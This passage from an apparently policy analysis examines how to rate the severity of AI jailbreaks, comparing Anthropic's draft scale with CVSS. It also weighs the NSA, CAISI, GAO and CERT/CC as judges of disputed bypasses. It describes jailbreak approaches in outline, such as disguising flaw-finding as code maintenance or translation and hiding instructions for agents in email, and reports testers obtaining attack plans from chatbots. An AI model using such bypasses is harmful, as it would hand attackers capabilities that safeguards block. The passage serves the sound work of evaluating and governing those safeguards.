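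Lutnick's letter of June 30 also attached conditions. DW, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Anthropic separately promised to give the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, and began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon and others. These promises may have done more than the new classifier to end the controls, because CAISI, according to Anthropic, considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong both before and after the repair.

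## A common scale for how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the Commerce Department could have agreed on every fact in Amazon's report and still disagreed about how serious it was. Anthropic compared Fable 5's answers with what other models could produce, while Sacks based his argument on what the safeguards were meant to block. "Minor" is a fair description under Anthropic's comparison but not under Sacks's, and more testing would not have settled which comparison to use. A severity scale sets the comparison before a case arises. When Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic wrote that the industry had no objective way to describe severity, so governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

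### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's June 30 post proposed four criteria, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
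| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks the technique works on | Only narrow targets | Several targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much human effort turns the jailbreak into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily someone can obtain the technique | It takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

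A few days later Anthropic turned the criteria into a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), which runs from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, critical. The scorer adds up the points for the four criteria and converts the total into a level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The scorer may raise the calculated level but not lower it. For example, the scorer might raise it if a single output is dangerous in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak.

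Capability gain counts for more than the other criteria. It is scored from 0 to 4, and a score of 0 means the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. This is sensible because a technique that anyone can find and use does no harm if it gives attackers nothing they lacked. But capability gain is also the hardest criterion to measure.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it that month would score high, assuming no other tool could find it then, but one that finds it today scores zero because every scanner detects it. Since the same finding gets different scores at different times, a score needs a date as well as an agreed list of tools.

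The comparison also makes each developer's score depend on other developers' safeguards. If a rival's model gives the same help to anyone who asks, a jailbreak of the better-protected model scores zero. That correctly measures what the one jailbreak adds. However, if several developers excuse their failures by citing one another's, every report could score zero while attackers still have plenty of help available.

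The July post also lists what Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block, so later disputes can start from a written record. It divides uses into prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Anthropic says it blocks all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, expects to block high-risk dual use until it can better identify legitimate users, and blocks much of the low-risk dual use as a safety margin.

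The list does not clearly support Anthropic's account of the Amazon bypass. It classes exploit development as high-risk dual use, and Anthropic writes that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By that standard, the classifiers seemingly should have stopped the exploit code in Amazon's report, which would put the code outside the safety margin. But the list also counts repairing known flaws as benign, so Anthropic could answer, just as consistently with the text, that Amazon's scripts were benign because they tested repairs.

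The risk categories for finding flaws depend on capability gain. Finding a flaw is high-risk if other widely available models would miss it, and low-risk otherwise. So the parties need to compare the model with others before they can decide whether a bypass breached an important safeguard.

### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system. One of the Forum's reports lists its members at the time of publication as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The system grades a jailbreak by the capability it adds, its scope and how easily someone can deploy it (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These closely match the first three of Anthropic's criteria. A rating system shared by competitors is more valuable than one company's draft because each competitor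 would have to apply it to its own models too.

A rating system also needs someone to assign scores and someone to hear objections, and Anthropic's draft provides for neither. The company invites researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 "for our review" through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, so Anthropic is the first to score reports about its own product. The draft allows a higher level where "it is judged" that the points understate the danger, but does not specify who makes that judgment. It also includes no way for a tester to appeal a score they think is too low.

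### One bypass, scored by both sides

A hypothetical case shows where two honest scorers would disagree. A model refuses to search programs for security flaws, so a tester asks it to translate each program into another programming language and note every place where the original might misbehave. On the first try, the notes identify real flaws in nine of ten test programs. A free public model, asked directly, finds flaws in six of the ten on its first try. Given fifty tries at each program, it finds flaws in the same nine, along with many false alarms. The tester reports the trick only to the developer.

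| Criterion | Tester's score | Developer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1, because one try replaces fifty tries and the sorting of false alarms | 0, because a free model finds the same flaws |
| Breadth | Moderate: several types of flaw | Moderate |
| Ease of weaponization | High: a single prompt | High |
| Discoverability | Full marks: anyone might think of it | 0: a trusted tester has kept it confidential |

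The tester gives capability gain one point and the last three criteria a total of T, for an overall score of T + 1. The developer gives capability gain zero, which ends the scoring, so the developer's overall score is zero. Their one-point disagreement on capability gain therefore determines whether the other three criteria count.

Both sides have their facts right, but they use different rules to compare the models. The tester gives both models one try, while the developer asks whether the free model can ever succeed. Anthropic's draft leans towards the tester on one point. It lowers the capability gain of a jailbreak whose output contains many false results, because the attacker then has to supply the expert judgement. In fairness, the free model's false alarms should count against it in the same way, but the draft does not mention this or say how many tries the comparison tools should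 get. Once the parties settle those two rules, a laboratory can test the question.

The disagreement over discoverability comes from the draft's wording. A technique so easy to find that it might as well be public gets the highest score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. An obvious trick that only one tester has reported fits both descriptions. The Amazon bypass, which presented a search for flaws as ordinary maintenance, may have been such a case until the press described it.

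### How CVSS scores software flaws

The software industry has scored flaws from 0 to 10 for two decades using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US nonprofit, owns CVSS, according to Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says Anthropic's proposal is explicitly modelled on CVSS.

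CVSS divides severity into how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much damage follows. The scorer picks an option from a short list for each question, and every option has a fixed number. Version 3.1, which many published scores still use, has the simplest arithmetic. For a flaw whose effects stay within one component, the base score is

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × V × K × P × U

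score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth 0, 0.22 or 0.56. If all three are zero, the score is zero. V depends on whether the attacker can work over a network, K on how complex the attack is, P on what account privileges it needs, and U on whether a victim has to do something, such as open a file.

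A flaw that an attacker can exploit over a network, with no privileges and no help from the victim, to do maximum damage scores 9.8 if the scorer considers the attack simple (K is 0.77, and 5.87 + 3.89 rounds up to 9.8). If the scorer considers it complex, K is 0.44 and the score is 5.87 + 2.22, which rounds up to 8.1. CVSS labels scores of 9.0 and above critical and those from 7.0 to 8.9 high, so the judgement about complexity alone determines which label this flaw gets.

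Version 4.0 drops this formula. FIRST sorted the possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, and experts compared the groups to rank them by severity. Scorers still answer the same sort of questions, so they can still disagree about the answers.

CVSS differs from Anthropic's scale, and the difference matters for disputes. A CVSS score describes the flaw itself and does not fall because other programs have similar flaws. An assessor can work out most of the score by studying how the software works. Scoring a jailbreak's capability gain on Anthropic's scale requires running an experiment on other products.

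### Disagreements over software scores

Even with fixed options and published definitions, people who use CVSS give the same flaw different scores. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* and found that they answered certain questions inconsistently for common types of flaw. In a follow-up, 59 participants scored flaws from the first survey again, and 68% of them gave a different severity rating. Scorers can therefore disagree with their own earlier judgement, even with no conflict of interest. Most participants knew of the system's problems and still found it useful.

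Training may not help people score flaws much better. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2018) compared how people with different backgrounds scored flaws with CVSS. Individual combinations of skills, including knowledge of the system under study, mattered more than years of experience or formal education.

Institutions disagree as well. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, has long published its own scores alongside those of vendors and other parties. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, examined about 25,000 flaws in 2023 that had scores from both the database and another source. The two scores differed for about 14,000, or 56%. The count does not show which score was right. Vendors know their products better but have a reason to score flaws low, while NVD analysts often work from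 a short public description and may assume the worst.

Severity scores for the same flaw can differ widely. In 2023 the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) listed an old bug in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and scored it 9.8 out of 10. The bug was in the setting for how long curl waits before retrying. It appeared only if someone set an extremely long wait, and the worst likely result was that curl retried too soon. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, objected publicly that it was not a security problem, and the NVD later cut the score to 3.3.

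Stenberg also asked for the entry to be removed from CVE, the public catalogue that gives each known software flaw an identifying number. MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the catalogue for the US government, kept the entry and marked it "disputed". The CVE programme uses this mark when one party denies that an issue is a vulnerability. The programme does not decide who is right, but it links to public material on the disagreement where it can.

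AI jailbreaks could use a similar mark, which would require much less than an adjudicator does. If a neutral record had shown in June that Amazon had reported a bypass and that Anthropic disputed its severity, the public would have known the question was open. The mark works for software partly because anyone with a copy of curl can check the bug. With a closed model, outsiders usually can't examine the version in question, so the entry could stay disputed forever.

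A jailbreak scale could copy the way CVSS scores are published. A CVSS score normally comes with a line of abbreviations that gives the answer to each question behind it, so when the NVD and a vendor differ, a reader can see whether they disagree about the complexity of the attack or the damage it does. Publishing a CJS-0 with its component scores, the list of comparison tools and the number of tries would similarly let readers see the argument over the free model's fifty tries, which a bare "CJS-0" would hide.

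### The cost of breaking a model

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, released on July 29, 2026, instead measures how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It reports this in dollars, so nobody has to assign points for seriousness.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes how FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their building blocks and wrote software that recombines them into new attacks. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models under identical conditions. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. For each model, the team then estimated how much an attacker with the same software would spend to reach FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

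| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $24 for cyber alone; $58 for every field tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found; probably above $14,000 |

Some of the successful attacks used building blocks from public forums and code repositories that a person could find in about fifteen minutes. The figures are also for an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, expert adjustments increased the number of universal jailbreaks roughly tenfold, so a skilled attacker might pay less than the table shows. The $14,000 figure is an estimate for one set of tools, and FAR.AI warns that it does not certify either model as secure.

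A scale based on cost avoids the argument over which outputs are serious, but it would not have settled the Fable 5 dispute, because it rates a model's defences as a whole and the dispute was about one bypass. A narrow technique such as Amazon's would probably fall short of the 75% threshold and leave the model's rating unchanged.

The results do matter for severity scores, because those scores depend on a comparison with other tools. If a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs $58, one scorer might count everything that model can do without safeguards as already available, while another might count only what it does when asked normally. Anthropic's draft refers to "comparable publicly deployed resources" without specifying which reading applies, and the first could reduce a positive capability gain to zero.

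The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests models for harmful capabilities, reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. Its tests of chemical and biological misuse cover 54 models. In November 2026, it reported a chance of 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon on chemical misuse. A percentage can distinguish between two well-defended models, whereas FAR.AI could report only that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had both withstood its attacks. Neither measure rates how serious a particular tester's finding is.

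### Developers as authors of the scale

The companies drafting these scales will be judged by them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) objects more broadly that "companies are deciding for themselves which models are dangerous". It proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies set AI hazard levels, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. These levels would apply to whole models, so they could not be used to score a jailbreak, but the same objection applies to companies writing their own jailbreak scales.

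This objection applies especially to the rule that scoring ends if the capability gain is zero. Anthropic published the rule in July, after finding in its own tests that weaker models could reproduce Amazon's exploit. Given those results, the bypass would probably rate CJS-0, the conclusion Anthropic had argued for all along. Developers also share an interest in a scale that scores most reports low, because low scores make another recall less likely.

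Still, the draft contains rules that a company protecting itself might have left out. Nobody can lower the calculated level, a public technique gets the highest score for discoverability, and one dangerous output can raise the level even if the jailbreak is narrow. Amazon, whose researchers reported the Fable 5 bypass, is one of the partners working on the scale, and Anthropic has asked governments, academics and civil society to criticize it. Developers also know the most about how their classifiers fail, so a scale written without them might be unworkable.

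Software vendors' employees have also helped to write CVSS, and people outside the industry still use it, partly because a vendor's score need not be the only one. The NVD could read the same description, choose different answers and publish a different score, as it did thousands of times. The NVD's scoring depends on public money and staff. In early 2024 it fell badly behind, leaving thousands of new flaws without its analysis.

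Jailbreaks have no equivalent of the NVD to provide a second score. CAISI belongs to the same institute, but it would need access to the disputed model and its classifiers, whereas the NVD could often work from a public description. The industry's plans do not include a second scorer in government. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies want to launch a standards body without government oversight by early 2027.

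Testers are in a weak position in the meantime. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers lack a safe and reliable way even to report jailbreaks to AI companies. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which publishes a rival measure and has its own stake in how the field judges safeguards. But better scoring rules cannot fix the problem they identify, because a developer can only score the findings that testers are willing to hand over.

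## The US bodies: NSA, CAISI and the June 2026 executive order

A government body that scores disputed jailbreaks would need people who can attack a model and permission to test the right version. Two US bodies come close to meeting both requirements. The NSA, part of the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, evaluates AI models by agreement with their developers. On June 2, 2026, a week before Fable 5 came out, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the leading role to the NSA and did not mention CAISI.

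### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cyber defence agency) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They must also set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The Commerce Department has input only at the design stage, through the director of NIST.

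Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model counts as covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The executive order places this access period before release to the other trusted partners, although news reports usually describe it as coming before public release. In a staged launch like that of Mythos, the release to partners could come months before the public one.

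The order states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. Ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence for Fable 5, but under its export control powers, which the order did not change. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer who thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't use the order to make the agency reconsider. The developer receives the agency's assessment only "as appropriate".

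None of these arrangements deals with safeguards. The classified benchmarks measure what a model can do, whereas a jailbreak dispute is about how much of that ability an ordinary user can reach. The benchmarks could still help an adjudicator by showing the most a successful jailbreak could unlock, but the NSA could not show classified results to an outside tester who disagreed with its conclusion.

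### The clearinghouse

Section 2(d) comes closer to assigning verification to a state body. It requires the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse must find and "validate" software flaws itself, keep its members from duplicating one another's searches, and coordinate the distribution of patches.

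These are flaws in ordinary software, including the many that AI models now find. The clearinghouse's remit would not cover a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, although it would cover a software flaw that someone found by using the bypass. Still, an organisation that regularly validates software flaws would acquire much of what it needs to judge disputed jailbreaks, such as a system for receiving reports, staff who can reproduce the reported flaws and contacts at the affected companies.

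The government calls the programme Gold Eagle. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts consider the government's promises about it overblown, though they think it could help organisations decide what to patch first. The NSA's role in the programme is a further difficulty, because the agency also keeps some software flaws for its own use.

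### The unpublished testing framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline and then declined to publish it. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Keeping the benchmarks secret makes sense because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to fail them, and a foreign government could learn which attacks worry the NSA. Neither danger applies to publishing the rules about who tests a model, how they protect the developer's secrets or how they choose trusted partners.

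White House staff went through the framework with companies on August 4. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes parts of the framework, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the review, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it and logs who does. Officials from several agencies take part, and these officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they plan to release.

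Two of these rules would help in a later dispute. If the government had tested a nearly final version, it would have a record of how the model behaved before the tester's report and any repair. The access logs would help establish who had tested it. But the framework covers the weeks before release, and Amazon's researchers found their bypass after release.

The framework understandably leaves out open models, since a government can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. But somebody still has to keep testing these models, because how much capability a jailbreak adds depends on what open models can already do.

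Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. Smaller developers complained too. Fortune (2026) reports that much of the industry does not know which models the framework covers or who the trusted partners are. Semafor points out that a company absent from the briefing might have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms. America's allies also lacked information, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. An article from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that only participating companies will see the details. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House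 framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Companies may well be more willing to hand over unreleased models if the arrangement stays private. That is a reason to keep the models and test results confidential, but the White House could do so and still publish the procedure. Because it hasn't, a tester who disputes the government's finding can't check whether officials followed their own rules.

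### How the NSA and CAISI compare

| | NSA | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent department | Defense | Commerce, through NIST |
| Basis for testing AI models | The June 2 order; voluntary for developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Agreements | Access of up to 30 days for developers who opt in | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| Budget | Secret; $10.8 billion requested for 2013, according to leaked documents | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 |
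| Staff clearances | All staff hold security clearances | Its 2025 mandate is for unclassified evaluations |
| Published AI work | Mostly security guidance | Evaluations of named models, and testing methods |

The budget figures are old and compare a huge spy agency with a single office, so they are a poor guide to how much each spends on testing AI. The NSA also keeps its computing power secret. But CAISI has far fewer resources of its own to draw on if a developer withholds help, and it would struggle to run several urgent investigations at once.

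#### Skill and access

The NSA has decades of experience in breaking into computers and defending them, and few organisations are better qualified to judge whether a piece of exploit code is dangerous. Jailbreak disputes also turn on how many times to repeat an attack and how to grade the answers, and CAISI has a stronger public record in this area. In tests of hijacked AI agents, it measured how much repetition raises an attacker's success rate. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that operates a computer. An attack combining them with agent hijacking worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Because OpenAI accepted the finding, the episode is evidence of CAISI's skill as a tester but doesn't show what would happen if a developer disputed its results.

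CAISI depends on agreements with developers for access to closed models. Its predecessor signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports. Rozen and Godoy's *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* describes the programme as giving government scientists access to unreleased models for risk assessments. At least one developer, Anthropic, has given US and UK government researchers its classifier system as well as its models, according to CyberScoop. Access to the classifier is the most useful kind for checking a disputed jailbreak, because the classifier is often what the tester got past. But CAISI cannot force a developer to provide this access, and neither can the NSA under the order.

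#### Independence

CAISI's position within the government is weak. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, then gave it its present name and a new mission in 2025. Neither step required a new law. In June 2026, the same week that Anthropic released Fable 5, Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on a White House directive curbing CAISI. Because its superiors can rewrite its mission at will, CAISI has reason to be careful about findings that embarrass them.

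Nobody could easily do the same to the NSA, but Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. The director's power is a little less concentrated than this suggests, because the NSA writes the benchmarks with the Treasury and CISA. But all three are parts of the same administration, and the director makes the final decision. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a memo issued a few days after the order also urged the national security agencies to form deeper partnerships with AI companies, which makes them business partners of the firms whose models the NSA is supposed to classify.

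#### Openness, fair procedure and correction

CAISI publishes evaluations that name the models and describe the tests. In July 2026, NIST added a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). The Commerce Department has been less open about the agreements. It announced the three new ones on May 5, but *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the details disappeared from its website within a week. The old link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's home page. The agreements determine what CAISI may test and publish, so their terms matter to anyone relying on its findings.

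Neither the NSA nor CAISI has a public procedure that lets a tester and a developer answer each other's evidence before it releases a finding. CAISI could adopt one fairly easily, since most of its work is unclassified. An NSA finding would be harder to challenge. Congress's intelligence committees and the agency's inspector general can examine classified work, but an outside tester can't supply a missing prompt or point out a grading error without seeing what the NSA did.

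### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI's best-known evaluation, published at the end of September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies. It did not need DeepSeek's permission because it could download the models' weights and run them itself.

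| Question | What CAISI reported |
|---|---|
| Capability | The best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance |
| Agent hijacking | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those using leading US models to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaks | With a common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the US models |
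| Political content | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models |

In the hijacking tests, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task such as sorting email. CAISI ran the tests in a simulated environment, where hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

The case against CAISI as a judge of Chinese models rests on its instructions. When Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he told it to evaluate American and "adversary" AI systems and to protect American technology from burdensome foreign regulation. In its AI Action Plan that July, the administration told CAISI to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. Lutnick welcomed the DeepSeek report as proof that "American AI dominates" and warned against relying on foreign AI. CAISI would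 have found it awkward to publish the opposite result under this mandate.

The best reply is that others can check the work. The DeepSeek weights are public, so a sceptic can download them and repeat the published tests, even if CAISI keeps some test questions private. The jailbreak result also fits with earlier work outside the government. In January 2025 the networking company Cisco and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful requests on DeepSeek R1 and got past its safeguards every time. The gap between 94% and 8% is also much too wide to be the result of slightly lenient grading.

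Cisco's test also shows how a mandate can influence a report without anyone falsifying a number. Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open model, failed on 96% of the same requests, almost as badly as R1, while OpenAI's o1-preview failed on 26%. An evaluator can make a Chinese model look uniquely unsafe or ordinary by choosing which American models to compare it with. CAISI's choice was defensible because it used leading models of the time and included an open one. The test of political content is more one-sided, because it measured how often models repeated the Chinese government's misleading claims but not the American government's.

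So the jailbreak and hijacking figures deserve more trust than the conclusions officials drew from them. In a dispute like the one over Fable 5, however, CAISI would instead be under pressure to favor the developer, an American company it has a mandate to support, and nobody could download the model to check CAISI's work. The mandate is therefore a bigger problem in disputes over American models than in those over the Chinese models that have drawn the criticism.

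CAISI's tests of Chinese open models could still provide a baseline for measuring capability gain in these disputes. If CAISI regularly published results from a fixed set of tasks with a fixed number of attempts, neither side could choose the comparison after seeing the tester's report.

### The NSA as a user of Mythos

The NSA has a different conflict of interest because, according to press reports, it uses Anthropic's Mythos to look for software flaws. In *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7, an anonymous US official said that Anthropic had worked with American intelligence agencies on a test in which Mythos found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government computer systems. One anonymous official is limited evidence, and the report does not establish which agency ran the test.

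Using Mythos would make the NSA a better judge in one respect. Its staff would know from experience, as few outsiders do, what the model does with few safeguards, which is the most that any jailbreak of Fable 5 could unlock.

Using Mythos would also give the NSA conflicting interests in the answer. If the agency finds valuable flaws with the model, it benefits when rivals can't use anything similar, so it may prefer strict limits on everyone else. But it also depends on Anthropic for continued access, which could make it reluctant to embarrass the company. Nobody outside could tell which interest had influenced a classified finding. The preference for strict limits is more than a theoretical worry, because the NSA reportedly wanted export controls on Anthropic's models before Amazon found its bypass.

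The order increases the conflict by letting the NSA's director decide which models are covered frontier models. The agency would then help determine how early it gets access to tools it wants to use. A separate evaluation team with no part in operations would reduce this problem, but outsiders would still have to trust that the team was separate.

### The audit office that tested chatbots itself

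The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, attacked four chatbots itself in covert tests in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated October 16, 2026 and released publicly on November 18, describes the tests.

GAO chose the four most used platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. After talking to experts, it selected two scenarios, one involving an explosive device and the other an attack on the electrical grid. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO assigned the platforms to the scenarios at random and referred to them by the letters A to D in its results. Each platform's safeguards responded by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts. GAO's testers got past them with common techniques, and every platform produced a plan in under 12 hours.

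GAO judged the plans viable based on its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts. This is a more demanding check than asking a language model whether an answer looks harmful, but the same organisation obtained the plans and decided whether they would work. In a dispute, a developer would want experts who had not helped choose the scenarios and did not know what GAO hoped to find.

The results show that all four platforms could produce such a plan. With only one scenario for each platform, they can't be used to rank the four, and they don't show how often an ordinary user would succeed.

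GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, but also said the platforms had turned it into workable plans in hours rather than weeks or months. Measuring the time saved would take a human uplift trial. The claim is plausible, since language models are good at gathering scattered information, but the amount of time saved is much less certain than the failure of the safeguards.

Officials from all four companies responded mildly, generally saying that they would keep improving the safety of their platforms. They may have accepted the findings, but GAO also identified them by letter, so none had to defend a particular result. GAO's standing as an adjudicator would face a harder test if it named a developer and the developer insisted that the plan was useless.

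GAO has a kind of independence that the NSA and CAISI lack. It answers to Congress, has no mandate to promote AI companies, and tested the platforms as an ordinary customer without asking permission. But as a customer, it could not switch off the safeguards for comparison or find out which classifier had failed, and by November the companies were selling newer models. GAO would be best suited to showing that a public product has a problem, or to auditing how CAISI or the NSA had handled a disputed report.

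### A route for reports that developers ignore

Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has handled software cases in which a tester's report gets no answer. It is part of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

CERT/CC expects people to contact the vendor first. If the vendor doesn't reply, or if a flaw affects several vendors at once, CERT/CC passes the report on and tries to get them to respond. It normally publishes 45 days after first contacting the vendor, whether or not there is a patch. The published note describes the flaw and lists each vendor as affected, not affected or unknown, with a statement from any vendor who wants to make one. A company can therefore dispute the finding in public, but can't prevent publication by not replying.

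The process can work for jailbreaks. In April 2025, CERT/CC published a note about two techniques that got past the safeguards of chatbots from several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. CERT/CC would need to apply the 45-day rule carefully to a severe universal jailbreak. A published software flaw is much less useful to attackers once everyone has installed the patch, but a developer may have no complete fix for a jailbreak, and a detailed note would amount to instructions for using it. CERT/CC could disclose the dispute and both sides' positions while keeping the technique confidential.

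This would work better when a vendor doesn't respond than when it disputes the vulnerability. CERT/CC's authority comes from its reputation and the threat of publication. It can't demand a copy of a closed model, and when it lists a vendor as "not affected", it may be relying only on the vendor's own statement.

Federal funding has also complicated the institute's independence. In 2016 a federal judge confirmed that its researchers had identified users of Tor, an anonymity network, in work funded by the Defense Department, and that police had obtained the results by subpoena. Researchers who send their findings to such an institute may reasonably ask who else can obtain them.

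### Outside assessors and resident examiners

The Federation of American Scientists would give the institute a larger role. Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint the institute and similar federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors of the government's AI evaluations. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff. Their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for federal use.

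This would give qualified people a role between the NSA's benchmarking and its verdict. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which also funds these centres, so they would be better placed to contradict a developer than to contradict the NSA. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners, which would address one of the main complaints about the August framework with very little harm to security.

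*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the November 2026 proposal for government hazard levels, suggests another arrangement, in which resident examiners would work inside the companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used a similar system since the 1970s. Its resident inspectors have offices at power plants and can walk around the site and look at records whenever they like.

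In June 2026, a resident examiner at Anthropic could have helped answer questions that are still open by preserving the classifiers as they stood when Amazon's report arrived, finding out whether an internal policy had already placed the blocked task in the safety margin, and counting the attempts Anthropic allowed each of the weaker models. The examiner could have started the same day, without Anthropic having to send its model anywhere.

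People who work beside a company's staff every day may come to see problems as the company does. The nuclear commission limits inspectors to seven years at one plant for this reason. Inspectors on site can also miss problems. The commission had resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio the whole time that acid was eating a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel. When workers discovered the hole in 2002, only a thin steel lining was left to hold back the pressure.

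Resident examiners would solve most of the problem of access, but they would have the same independence problems as the agency that employed them. An examiner employed by CAISI would have worked for Lutnick, whose department imposed the controls on Fable 5. One employed by the NSA might have been unable to tell Amazon's researchers what they had got wrong.

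## Testing by agreement and testing by law: the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office

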